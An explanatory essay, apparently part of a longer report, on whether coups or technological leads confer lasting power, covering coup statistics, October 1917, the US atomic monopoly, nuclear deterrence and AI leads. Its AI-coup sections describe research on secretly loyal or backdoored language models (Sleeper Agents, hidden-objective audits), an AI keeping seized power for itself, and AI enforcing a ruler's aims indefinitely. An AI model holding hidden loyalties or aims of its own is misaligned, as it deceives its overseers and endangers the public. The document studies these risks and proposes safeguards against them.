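Wealth might count for even more than it did in the world wars, if the war lasts long enough. Harrison describes an army as a network of people, each of whom has to believe that the others will fight. Commanders have always had to maintain that belief, and the Russian army stopped fighting in 1917 when its soldiers lost it. Robots don't need to be persuaded to fight, so a government that has them can start a war its own people would have refused to fight.

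## How much can a coup decide?

Soldiers can refuse to join a coup, just as they can refuse to fight a war, and the outcome of most coups depends on whether they do. When enough of them go along, a small group can take control of a whole country. In May 1961, the South Korean general Park Chung-hee seized power with about 3,500 troops from an army of some 600,000, and he ruled for 18 years. Muammar Gaddafi was a 27-year-old army officer when he took over Libya in 1969, and he ruled for 42 years.

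Coups are the hardest case for the optimistic claim. An investor's returns depend on its starting wealth, and an army's chances depend at least partly on its size. But successful plotters gain control of whatever the state commands, including the taxes of people who hate them. Suppose a group with 0.01 percent of the world's resources takes over a state that controls 30 percent. If the group had instead grown at 3 percent a year while everyone else grew at 2 percent, it would have needed more than 850 years to reach the same share.

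A restrained party can't easily stage a coup of its own. Few people ever command troops near a capital, and a party that believes in lawful government would lose what it wanted to protect if it seized power by force. It can only try to stop others from doing so, and its expected loss depends on how likely a coup is.

### How often do coups succeed?

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting leader. They count it as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They found 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 succeeded:

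| Region | Attempts, 1950–2010 | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 169 | 51.5% |
| Americas | 145 | 48.3% |
| Middle East | 72 | 45.8% |
| Asia | 59 | 55.9% |
| Europe | 12 | 33.3% |

Coups have become much rarer. Twelve succeeded in 1963 and twelve in 1966, but in the 2000s there were only three or four attempts a year. By 2024, Powell and Thyne's updated data contained 245 successful coups, according to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, out of about 490 attempts. Only about 35 of those attempts came after 2010. These totals may change, since Powell and Thyne announced in August 2026 that they would soon revise the data substantially. The totals also depend on how a coup is defined. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which uses broader definitions, lists 443 successful coups and 352 failed attempts between 1945 and 2023.

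A failed coup can bring prison or death, so people mostly attempt one when they think they will win. The success rate of about half therefore doesn't mean that any general who tried would have an even chance. The same kind of selection makes democracies look good at winning the wars they choose to start.

Most coups also happen in countries with little global influence. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) describes soldiers overthrowing governments since 2020 in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger, Gabon, Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau, which together produce well under 1 percent of world output. Coup counts therefore provide little evidence about the chance of a coup in the United States or China, where one would matter most to the rest of the world.

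Many successful coups haven't lasted, either. In *Electoral Reversals*, Goemans and Marinov (2011) found that the great majority of successful coups before 1990 installed a lasting leader, while most of those after 1990 led to competitive elections. They attributed much of the change to international pressure. Yekple and Mitkov cite a finding that coup leaders between 2002 and 2020 typically gave up power after 22 days. This trend may now be reversing, as the leaders of the recent African coups have postponed elections or held them only to confirm themselves in office.

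Those who seize power this way also risk being overthrown themselves. General Abdourahamane Tchiani took over Niger in 2023, and in August 2026 his forces fought for several hours in the capital against soldiers who were apparently trying to remove him, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026).

### How much does the ruler matter?

Coups tend to happen in countries that are already in trouble, so comparing the years before and after one can mislead. If the economy shrinks after a coup, it might have shrunk anyway. A fairer test would use cases where chance decided whether the ruler stayed in power.

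Assassination attempts come close to a random test of how much a leader matters. On 8 November 1939, Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall earlier than planned, 13 minutes before a bomb went off near the speaker's platform. Jones and Olken (2009), in *Hit or Miss?*, collected 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 killed their target. Whether a bullet hits or misses is largely luck, so countries where an attempt failed show what would probably have happened in the others if the leader had lived.

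Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the year after the assassination of an autocrat than in the year after a failed attempt on one, and these moves tended to last. Killing a democratic leader had little effect on institutions.

This is good evidence that a single person can change how a country is governed. It also means that most autocracies didn't become democracies after their ruler was assassinated. The comparison can't fully separate the effect of a leader's death from that of a leader's survival, because a ruler who narrowly escapes may become more repressive. A coup could change more than an assassination, because coup leaders usually choose the next ruler as well as removing the current one.

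In an earlier paper, *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Jones and Olken studied economic growth after leaders died in office of natural causes or in accidents. They found that these deaths changed growth in autocracies but not in democracies. They estimated that a fairly typical difference in leader quality changes growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, which over twenty years would make a country about a third richer or poorer.

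*Political Man on Horseback* (Meyersson 2016) compares countries where coups succeeded with countries where they failed. Whether a coup succeeds depends less on luck than whether a bullet hits its target, since a weak government is easier to overthrow and may also manage the economy badly. Meyersson therefore also matched countries with similar ones and followed them over time, which gave much the same results. Coups against autocrats had no clear effect on growth and sometimes seemed to help. Coups against elected leaders reduced growth by roughly one percentage point a year for a decade, leaving a country about 10 percent poorer than it would have been. More recently, the International Monetary Fund estimated that a coup reduces growth by around 2.3 percentage points in the same year, as reported by allAfrica (2026).

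An ordinary coup, then, does about as much economic damage as a serious recession. But who influences the long-run future depends more on what a new ruler does with the state than on how fast its economy grows.

### How much depended on October 1917?

The Bolshevik takeover of Russia is the best example of a seizure of power that affected the whole world. Tsar Nicholas II abdicated in March 1917, in the middle of the First World War. A Provisional Government took over and kept fighting the war, although its army was falling apart and peasants were seizing land. On 7 November (25 October in the old Russian calendar), the Bolsheviks took control of the capital, Petrograd, with very little bloodshed. They had a few hundred thousand members in a country of more than 150 million.

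(Powell and Thyne's definition would probably exclude this, because the Bolsheviks came from outside the government. But it had the feature that matters here, since a small group gained control of a large state.)

The Bolsheviks were not popular enough to win power by election. In the Constituent Assembly election later that month, they got about a quarter of the vote, well behind the Socialist Revolutionaries. They let the assembly meet for one day in January 1918 and then shut it down.

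On Maddison's figures, the territory that became the Soviet Union produced 8.6 percent of world output in 1913 and 9.4 percent in 1973. The revolution hardly changed the country's share of the world economy, but it greatly changed what its rulers did with that share. The Bolsheviks founded the Communist International, which helped set up the Chinese Communist Party in 1921. After the Second World War, Soviet occupation put Kim Il-sung in power in North Korea. Much of the influence that the Chinese civil war and the Korean War later decided can therefore be traced to the 1917 coup in Petrograd.

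It is harder to say how much of this depended on the seizure itself. The Provisional Government was so weak that it would probably have fallen anyway. The Bolsheviks already had majorities in the soviets (elected councils of workers and soldiers) of Petrograd and Moscow, and a national congress of soviets was about to meet. Alexander Rabinowitch's *The Bolsheviks Come to Power* (1976) shows that many of the congress's delegates wanted a coalition of all the socialist parties. The Bolsheviks struck just before the congress opened, and their main rivals walked out in protest, leaving them to form a government alone.

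The timing also depended heavily on Vladimir Lenin, who was in exile in Switzerland until April 1917, when Germany let him cross its territory in the hope of weakening Russia. In October he persuaded his party's leaders to plan an armed uprising, though two of his most senior colleagues voted against it. Without him, the most likely alternatives were a socialist coalition or a military dictatorship, and it's not obvious that either would have tried to spread revolution abroad.

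After taking Petrograd, the Bolsheviks still had to win the rest of Russia in a civil war that killed millions of people and lasted until the early 1920s. The seizure gave them the biggest cities, the centre of the railway network and most of the army's stores of weapons, which helped them a great deal, but they could still have lost. The First World War had made the seizure possible by breaking the old army. Any estimate of how much of what followed was due to the coup alone would be a guess.

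### What if a coup needed nobody's cooperation?

The Bolsheviks succeeded partly because very few soldiers were willing to defend the government. In other cases, soldiers have stopped a coup by refusing to take part. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners held President Mikhail Gorbachev captive for three days, but elite troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament, and the attempt collapsed. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Within hours, legislators got into the building and voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court, which later removed Yoon from office, partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

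In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in established democracies. Their argument is about AI that is more capable than people at most kinds of work and can replace soldiers and officials, so it doesn't yet apply to an army that consists mainly of humans. Davidson discusses the argument, starting with how coups work without AI, in episode 46 of Filan's podcast AXRP (2025).

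They describe several ways a few people could gain control of such systems. A head of state could replace human staff with AI that obeys no one else. Powell and Thyne's figures leave out such cases, since they exclude leaders who seize extra powers while in office. The people who build an AI system could make it secretly loyal to them, even after a government buys it. Or a few officials or executives could keep the most capable systems to themselves and gain a large advantage in planning, persuasion and weapons development.

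Replacing commanders with copies of a single AI system could make a coup much easier or almost impossible. Suppose a coup needs ten commanders, and each has a 90 percent chance of obeying an illegal order. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is only 35 percent. If copies of one AI system hold all ten posts, they will probably all make the same decision, so the chance is about 90 percent. But if training makes the system refuse 99 times out of 100, the plotter has only a 1 percent chance, and no bribe or threat will improve it. Much therefore depends on how developers train a few systems and on who can change that training.

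Some evidence suggests that hidden loyalties are technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave well until they encountered a particular signal. Standard safety training didn't remove the hidden behaviour. These were research models with simple triggers, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could hide a loyalty in a system that many experts had examined.

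### Can safeguards replace reluctant soldiers?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to forbid anyone from using their systems to seize power, and to enforce that rule against their own executives. They also want companies to check systems for secret loyalties, protect them from tampering, and share their best systems with several independent groups, so that no small group has an overwhelming advantage. They want governments to set rules for their own use of AI, supervise the leading developers more closely, and buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier. These measures would be easier to agree on early, while nobody knows who would be in a position to seize power.

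Using several suppliers would help only if their systems could stop one another. Suppose a plotter has an independent 10 percent chance of corrupting each supplier's system, and a government uses three. If the plot needs all three systems, the chance of corrupting them falls to 0.1 percent. But if one is enough, having three suppliers raises the chance from 10 to 27 percent.

Checking for secret loyalties looks possible but unreliable. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's internals or training data. This suggests that outside inspectors need much more access than ordinary customers get, and that the people who control this access could obstruct an audit.

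Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues have since developed the idea of AI that refuses illegal orders. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), they argue that developers should design AI agents to obey a core set of laws even when the people they work for want otherwise. They worry about "AI henchmen", which would be loyal but without the scruples or fear of punishment that restrain human henchmen.

This proposal is hard to reconcile with the optimistic claim. Christiano's argument relies on AI that serves its principal faithfully, but Davidson and his colleagues fear a coup by a principal whose AI is perfectly faithful. Their solution requires AI that sometimes disobeys, which is also dangerous because the AI might misjudge what is legal. In a real crisis, both sides usually claim to be defending the constitution. A ruler who controls the legislature and the courts can also change the law first.

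Sharing the most capable systems widely makes it harder for one group to dominate, but it also gives more people the chance to misuse them. Anyone who seized power with AI would have to trust it completely, because an AI with aims of its own might keep the power for itself. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one might go ahead anyway, and the AI could end up in charge.

Some researchers also think coups are too narrow a worry. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence without anybody breaking the law, once governments no longer need their work or taxes. Rules against illegal seizures of power wouldn't prevent that.

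### Could such a regime last?

A coup decides much less if its results are soon reversed, and rulers have usually had most to fear from the people around them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, pressure for democracy 30, assassins 20 and foreign intervention 16.

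Fear of coups also makes many dictators weaker. They promote officers for loyalty instead of skill, and divide their armed forces so that no general becomes too strong. AI that was both loyal and competent would let them stop.

A regime with a 5 percent chance of falling each year has an even chance of surviving for about 14 years. The following table shows the effect of removing the causes of its fall in stages, using Svolik's proportions. It treats the fall of a leader as the fall of a regime, which is a simplification.

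| What can still bring the regime down | Yearly risk | Even chance of lasting |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 5% | 14 years |
| Everything except coups | 1.6% | 43 years |
| Only foreign intervention | 0.26% | about 260 years |

Loyal AI could make a regime last much longer without making it permanent. To have an even chance of surviving a million years, a regime would need a yearly risk of falling below one in 1.4 million.

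Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could make even this possible. Human institutions change because their members die, disagree or forget what the founders wanted. A digital record of the founders' aims can be copied exactly, and AI systems could check later decisions against it. Copies of these systems could be stored in many places so that no accident would destroy them all. The systems would not age and, if their training worked, would not defect. The three think an institution of this kind could pursue the same aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if it also had no serious rivals.

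Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, in *When Dictators Die* (2016), studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in about nine cases out of ten. But a surviving regime can still change direction. The Chinese Communist Party stayed in power after Mao Zedong died in 1976, and within a few years his successors had reversed his economic policies. An AI system that enforced a dead ruler's wishes could prevent that kind of correction as well as a revolt.

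The argument assumes that somebody can train AI to follow complicated aims reliably for a very long time. A tiny error that might not matter over ten years could matter over a million. The first ruler might also deliberately leave room for change. The argument also requires that the ruler have no rivals, which is hard to achieve, so a coup would be most dangerous in a country that could go on to outgrow the rest of the world.

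A ruler who was secure at home but surrounded by stronger countries would keep much less long-run influence. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, through two successions and a famine that killed hundreds of thousands of people. It faces no organised opposition inside the country, but North Korea is far poorer than South Korea.

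## Does winning a race for a key technology bring lasting power?

A government can hope to overtake all its rivals at once by being first to develop a key technology. The clearest historical test is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which began when the United States exploded its first bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 and ended when the Soviet Union exploded its own on 29 August 1949.

A country can win a race for an important technology without committing much of its wealth. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, cost about $2 billion. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts this at 0.4 percent of American output, but that was the share in the most expensive year, and the average over the war was closer to a quarter of a percent. The United States now spends about eight times that peak share on its military every year.

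### Four years with the only bombs

For most of its atomic monopoly, the United States had very few bombs. According to figures that the historian David Alan Rosenberg published in 1982, it had nine in the middle of 1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in the middle of 1948. None of them was ready to use, and 39 men needed more than two days to assemble each one. The Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* describes a plan to answer a Soviet attack by dropping 196 atomic bombs on 20 cities. The stockpile contained nine bombs at the time, and the planners had no reliable information about it.

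Even a larger attack might not have won a war. In 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that the bombing would kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. But they also estimated that the Soviet government wouldn't surrender and that its army could still overrun Western Europe.

Some people wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly before it ended. Hendrycks and his co-authors write that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. But Russell mostly argued for threatening war unless the Soviet government accepted international control of atomic energy. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability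 to make atomic weapons. The historian Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war became widespread, though its supporters were often cryptic about it because Americans disliked the thought of striking first.

Others hoped the bomb would help in negotiations. Secretary of State James Byrnes expected it to make the Soviet Union easier to deal with at a conference in London in September 1945. The Soviet foreign minister joked about the bomb and conceded nothing. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin, although it had no atomic bombs and the United States had about 50. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but they weren't equipped to carry atomic weapons. An airlift supplied the city until the Soviet government gave up the blockade eleven months later.

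The United States also offered to give up its nuclear monopoly if other countries accepted international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven proposals for such control between July 1944 and June 1946. The best known, the American Baruch Plan, would have had an international authority run the world's uranium mines and reactors, and the United States would have given up its bombs once inspections and penalties were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither government trusted the other enough to go first, which is the commitment problem that also makes some wars hard to avoid.

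The American monopoly on nuclear weapons ended sooner than the government expected. In July 1949, its intelligence analysts still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. But spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had passed the American design to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb was close to a copy.

The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and didn't come to dominate the world. It had other advantages too. Battle (2026) points out in *Atomic Cowboys* that the United States had come through the war relatively unharmed, while Britain was close to a financial crisis and the Soviet Union had a huge amount to rebuild. Yet during those years communist governments took control of most of Eastern Europe, and the Chinese Communists won most of their civil war.

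A monopoly of this kind can still be dangerous. American leaders thought the public wouldn't tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, and they didn't want another war. A government with fewer scruples might have built bombs faster and used them. The American advantage also outlasted the monopoly. By June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them, while Soviet bombers could reach America only on one-way flights. The case shows that a winner that holds back can lose its lead within a few years, but this is little reassurance if the next winner doesn't hold back.

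Developing nuclear weapons early did bring one lasting privilege. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and is still in force, recognises only five countries as nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a device before 1967. Italian diplomats called it the first unequal treaty of the twentieth century. But the privilege went to every country that tested a device within about twenty years of the first test, including China, then one of the poorest countries in the world.

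### Do nuclear weapons make threats work?

A country with a powerful weapon may be able to get what it wants through threats alone. Political scientists distinguish deterrence, which is persuading others not to act, from compellence, which is making them give something up or change course. Compellence matters more here because it's how the leading country would turn a technological advantage into a larger share of influence.

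In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) examined more than 200 military threats of this second kind from 1918 to 2001 and found that nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than other countries. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of their later book, reports that states with nuclear weapons succeeded 20 percent of the time, and states without them 32 percent. Nuclear states succeeded only 16 percent of the time when they threatened a country without nuclear weapons.

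The count includes threats that never mentioned nuclear weapons. In the book's chapter *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann explain that explicit nuclear threats are rare, and that many scholars think the weapons give a country leverage even when nobody mentions them. If so, the leverage should appear in the overall success rate, but it doesn't.

These numbers are small, though. Nuclear states succeeded only 10 times in about 50 attempts, and six more successes would have closed the gap, so how crises are classified can matter a lot. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of reviews of the book, Kyle Beardsley questions whether some findings depend on which country counts as the challenger, using the Cuban Missile Crisis as an example.

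A success rate also leaves out how much a country demanded. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva gives the example of strong states that demand 90 percent of what is in dispute and weak states that demand 30 percent. If both succeed half the time, the strong states gain three times as much. In the same journal issue as Sechser and Fuhrmann's paper, Matthew Kroenig reported that the state with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win a nuclear crisis. He defended this result in another Duck of Minerva post, writing that it held both among all states and among nuclear states alone.

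Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, think both sides of this debate have neglected how crises start. A country that knows it is outmatched usually backs down before a crisis begins, so the crises that do occur tend to be between countries well matched in strength and commitment. A large nuclear advantage should help mainly when the threat comes as a surprise. In an earlier paper, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), they found a success rate of 30 percent.

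Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation of why nuclear threats are weak is more useful for thinking about AI than their percentages are. They argue that threats work when a country could take what it wants, or could punish a refusal without suffering much for it. Nuclear weapons allow neither, because they ruin what they hit and horrify everyone else. But a technology that could quietly switch off a rival's power grid, or defeat its army with few deaths, would allow both. The poor record of nuclear threats is therefore weak evidence about whether such a technology would bring dominance.

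### What would count as a decisive lead in AI?

Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" leaves open how big a lead must be before its holder can dominate the world. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang distinguish two levels. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat its rivals in most kinds of conflict, but the rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A country with a "strategic monopoly" could also prevent nuclear retaliation, leaving the others at its mercy. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* similarly defines decisive strategic advantage as the ability to disable every other country's nuclear weapons without suffering unacceptable damage.

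A lead in AI might last because AI could speed up all military research at once. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe 10,000 copies of an AI, each doing world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year, and the leader might keep its advantage for years or indefinitely.

Mitre (2025) gives a similar example in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his testimony to the US Senate, which is based on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd for the research organisation RAND. An AI company announces that it can produce the equivalent of a million top programmers at the touch of a button. These programmers might find so many weaknesses in an enemy's computers that a first cyberattack would leave the enemy unable to hit back.

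But Mitre also gives a reason to doubt that the first country to develop AI will benefit most. He says that in the history of military innovation, being able to adopt a technology has mattered more than inventing it first. Britain invented the tank, for example, but Germany made better use of tanks in 1940. If this applies to AI, a country that is a year behind but reorganises its army quickly could benefit more than the inventor. A cautious country would then lose more by being slow to use AI than by being slow to develop it.

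Goldstein and Salib argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) that the answer depends on whether nuclear deterrence survives. If it does, the winner of the race won't rule the world, because its rivals can still threaten to destroy it. But the winner could win proxy wars, since nuclear powers don't usually risk their own cities over another country's territory. On this view, an America that lost the race could defend itself, but it probably couldn't stop China from expanding in the South China Sea. That would be a large transfer of influence, although the loser would keep its independence.

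### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that AI probably won't end deterrence. In a 2026 podcast with 80,000 Hours, they explained that to avoid retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy all of its enemy's weapons, cut the communications that order their launch, or shoot down whatever the enemy fired back.

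Submarines are the hardest to find. The ocean covers well over 100 million square miles, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but the other side could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. One missed submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads. Cutting off a submarine's communications might not stop it from firing, because British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may have ordered them to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed.

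A first strike must be almost perfect to prevent nuclear retaliation. Suppose the enemy has 300 weapons and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one before launch. On average three survive, and the chance that none does is only 5 percent. If missile defences stop nine out of ten survivors, the chance that nothing gets through rises to 74 percent, leaving about a one in four chance of losing at least one city. This assumes that failures are independent, but one good decoy might fool the whole defence system, or one intelligence breakthrough might reveal every launcher, and the attacker couldn't rehearse the strike to find out whether either would happen.

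Military planners disagree about whether a first strike has to destroy an enemy's entire arsenal to be useful. Most academics think a country would gain nothing from destroying 90 percent of it, since the remaining 10 percent would still devastate the attacker. The American government has long held that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, AI could make American threats more believable well before it made a perfect first strike possible.

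Pimpale (2026) makes the opposing case in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, published in June 2026, arguing that deterrence has survived because disarming an enemy is too expensive, not because it is physically impossible. If a nuclear missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the side building missiles wins the competition. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. The country leading in AI could then afford radar satellites that detect submarines' wakes, underwater drones that follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles would need smaller warheads, so a first strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, and leaders might be less reluctant to order it.

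The numbers don't quite support this. In Pimpale's example, the balance tips when the cost of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. A tenfold reduction would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. His evidence on costs comes from the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend about half to two-thirds of their money on research and administration. If AI did all of that work for free, their costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require large savings in manufacturing and parts. Pimpale expects some savings there, because a $100,000 satellite navigation device may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

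He also assumes that the defender's costs stay the same because it has no comparable AI. Winter-Levy points out that a defender doesn't need the best technology to hide a submarine or build a decoy. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, goes further and argues that AI may help with deception more than with detection. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts his idea of AI as a "fog of war machine", which protects deterrence by hiding weapons, with the fears of Hendrycks and his co-authors. Hendrycks and his co-authors also mention such a machine, but they describe it as a possible superweapon because it could hide an attacker's intentions too.

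Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on how fast AI progress becomes a military advantage and how fast threatened countries adapt. Similarly, during the Cold War, the Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter from the 1960s to the 1980s, and the US Navy became good at tracking them, though never good enough for a disarming strike. If AI went from below human ability to far above it within months, a country could gain a more dangerous advantage before its rivals adapted. They might not even notice, because a country that used AI to analyse intelligence it already had wouldn't need to build anything they could see.

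Lalwani and Winter-Levy accept that this would change their conclusion, although armies would need time to test new systems and leaders would still have to trust them. Their case looks stronger if progress is gradual, while Pimpale's looks stronger if one country gains a long lead that rivals can't close. Both sides agree that countries that merely fear losing their deterrent may build more weapons and put them on higher alert, which would make an accidental war more likely.

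### Would rivals let anyone win?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect other countries to stop a bid for dominance. A rival could bribe employees, corrupt training data, attack a data centre's cooling system or, as a last resort, fire missiles at it. Governments could expect this, so none would dare to try for a monopoly. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

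Unlike the first Manhattan Project, an enormous data centre is hard to hide from satellites. Building it underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still get in. Hendrycks and his co-authors think deterrence is needed because competition makes governments accept terrible risks. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton was willing to accept a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. They fear officials in an AI race might accept a 10 percent chance of losing control, which is more than 30,000 times as high.

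If MAIM worked, a cautious country could hold back a reckless leader without racing. But it would have to be willing to attack the leader's computers, and to do so in time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours some deterrence but considers it implausible that threats could halt AI progress permanently. If AI projects became well protected against hacking and other sabotage, rivals could attack them only with missiles, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Pimpale adds that sabotage works only early on, because a leader that is far enough ahead has already trained the systems it needs.

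Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, see the belief in a lasting first-mover advantage as a danger in itself, because it encourages an all-out race. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against whatever rivals develop, whether or not the United States comes first. A restrained principal might want to behave in much the same way. The strategy depends on having time to recover from a rival's breakthrough, and therefore on how long leads last.

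### How long do AI leads last now?

One way to measure a lead in AI is to compare closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated how long open-weight models took to match the scores of closed ones. Epoch AI collects its own similar estimates in *Open-weight models*, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made its own in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

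| Published | Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking and cyber defence | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking and cyber defence | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 93 days |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Amazon's Ergo, general ability | 177 days |

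The American nuclear monopoly lasted about 16 times as long as Kimi's lag. The lag in general ability has stayed at three or four months for more than a year, despite American limits on chip sales to China. The lag in cyber skills, which matter more for a surprise attack, is longer. AISI found that it had narrowed from between 6 and 10 months in 2025, though Epoch AI's later figure is at the top of AISI's new range.

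These figures cover only models that companies have released. Both countries have others, so the figures don't measure the gap between the American and Chinese governments. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* quotes security expert Carlos Perez, who warns that the real gap could be smaller or larger because China uses models that outsiders can't examine. The figures also don't show how many copies of a model each country can run. If two countries have equally good AI, the one with ten times as many chips has ten times as many digital workers.

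*The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that a lead of months has almost no military value, because armed forces take years to adopt AI. That seems right at the present pace. It would be less true if AI did most of the work of adopting it, or if progress sped up so much that three months brought several years' worth of advances at today's rate.

### Can chip controls make a lead longer?

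The American government is trying to lengthen its lead by restricting computing power. It had already limited exports of the best AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. Data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies now need a licence for advanced chips, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

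The best early estimate of the rule's effect comes from unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). They said Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. Suppose each new Kimi is three months behind when it comes out, then falls another month behind every month until the next one. Its average lag is then six months if releases come every six months, and nine months if they come once a year.

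On these assumptions, the rule would add about three months to the lead over one company. Less computing power might also make each new model worse, which would lengthen the lead further, but other Chinese companies might fill the gap. The rule may not cut off access entirely. Governments can grant licences, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on 3 December that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News. Even with a few extra months, the lead would be far shorter than the years armies need to adopt new technology.

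### What has restraint cost Anthropic?

The racers discussed so far have been countries, but companies run the race day to day. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, offers a partial test of what a company can lose by showing restraint. It asked the US government for assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems.

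The government had issued two designations under different laws, so Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

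The dispute hasn't stopped the company from growing. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The Pentagon's July 2025 contract with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million, or about 1 percent of that quarter's revenue.

This doesn't show that restraint cost Anthropic nothing, because nobody knows how much revenue it would have earned if it had accepted the government's terms. Defence contractors may have avoided Claude because of the designation, while other customers may have chosen it because they liked the company's position. Revenue growth slowed from about 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, but that is hard to attribute to the dispute, since few companies could keep more than doubling their revenue every three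 months.

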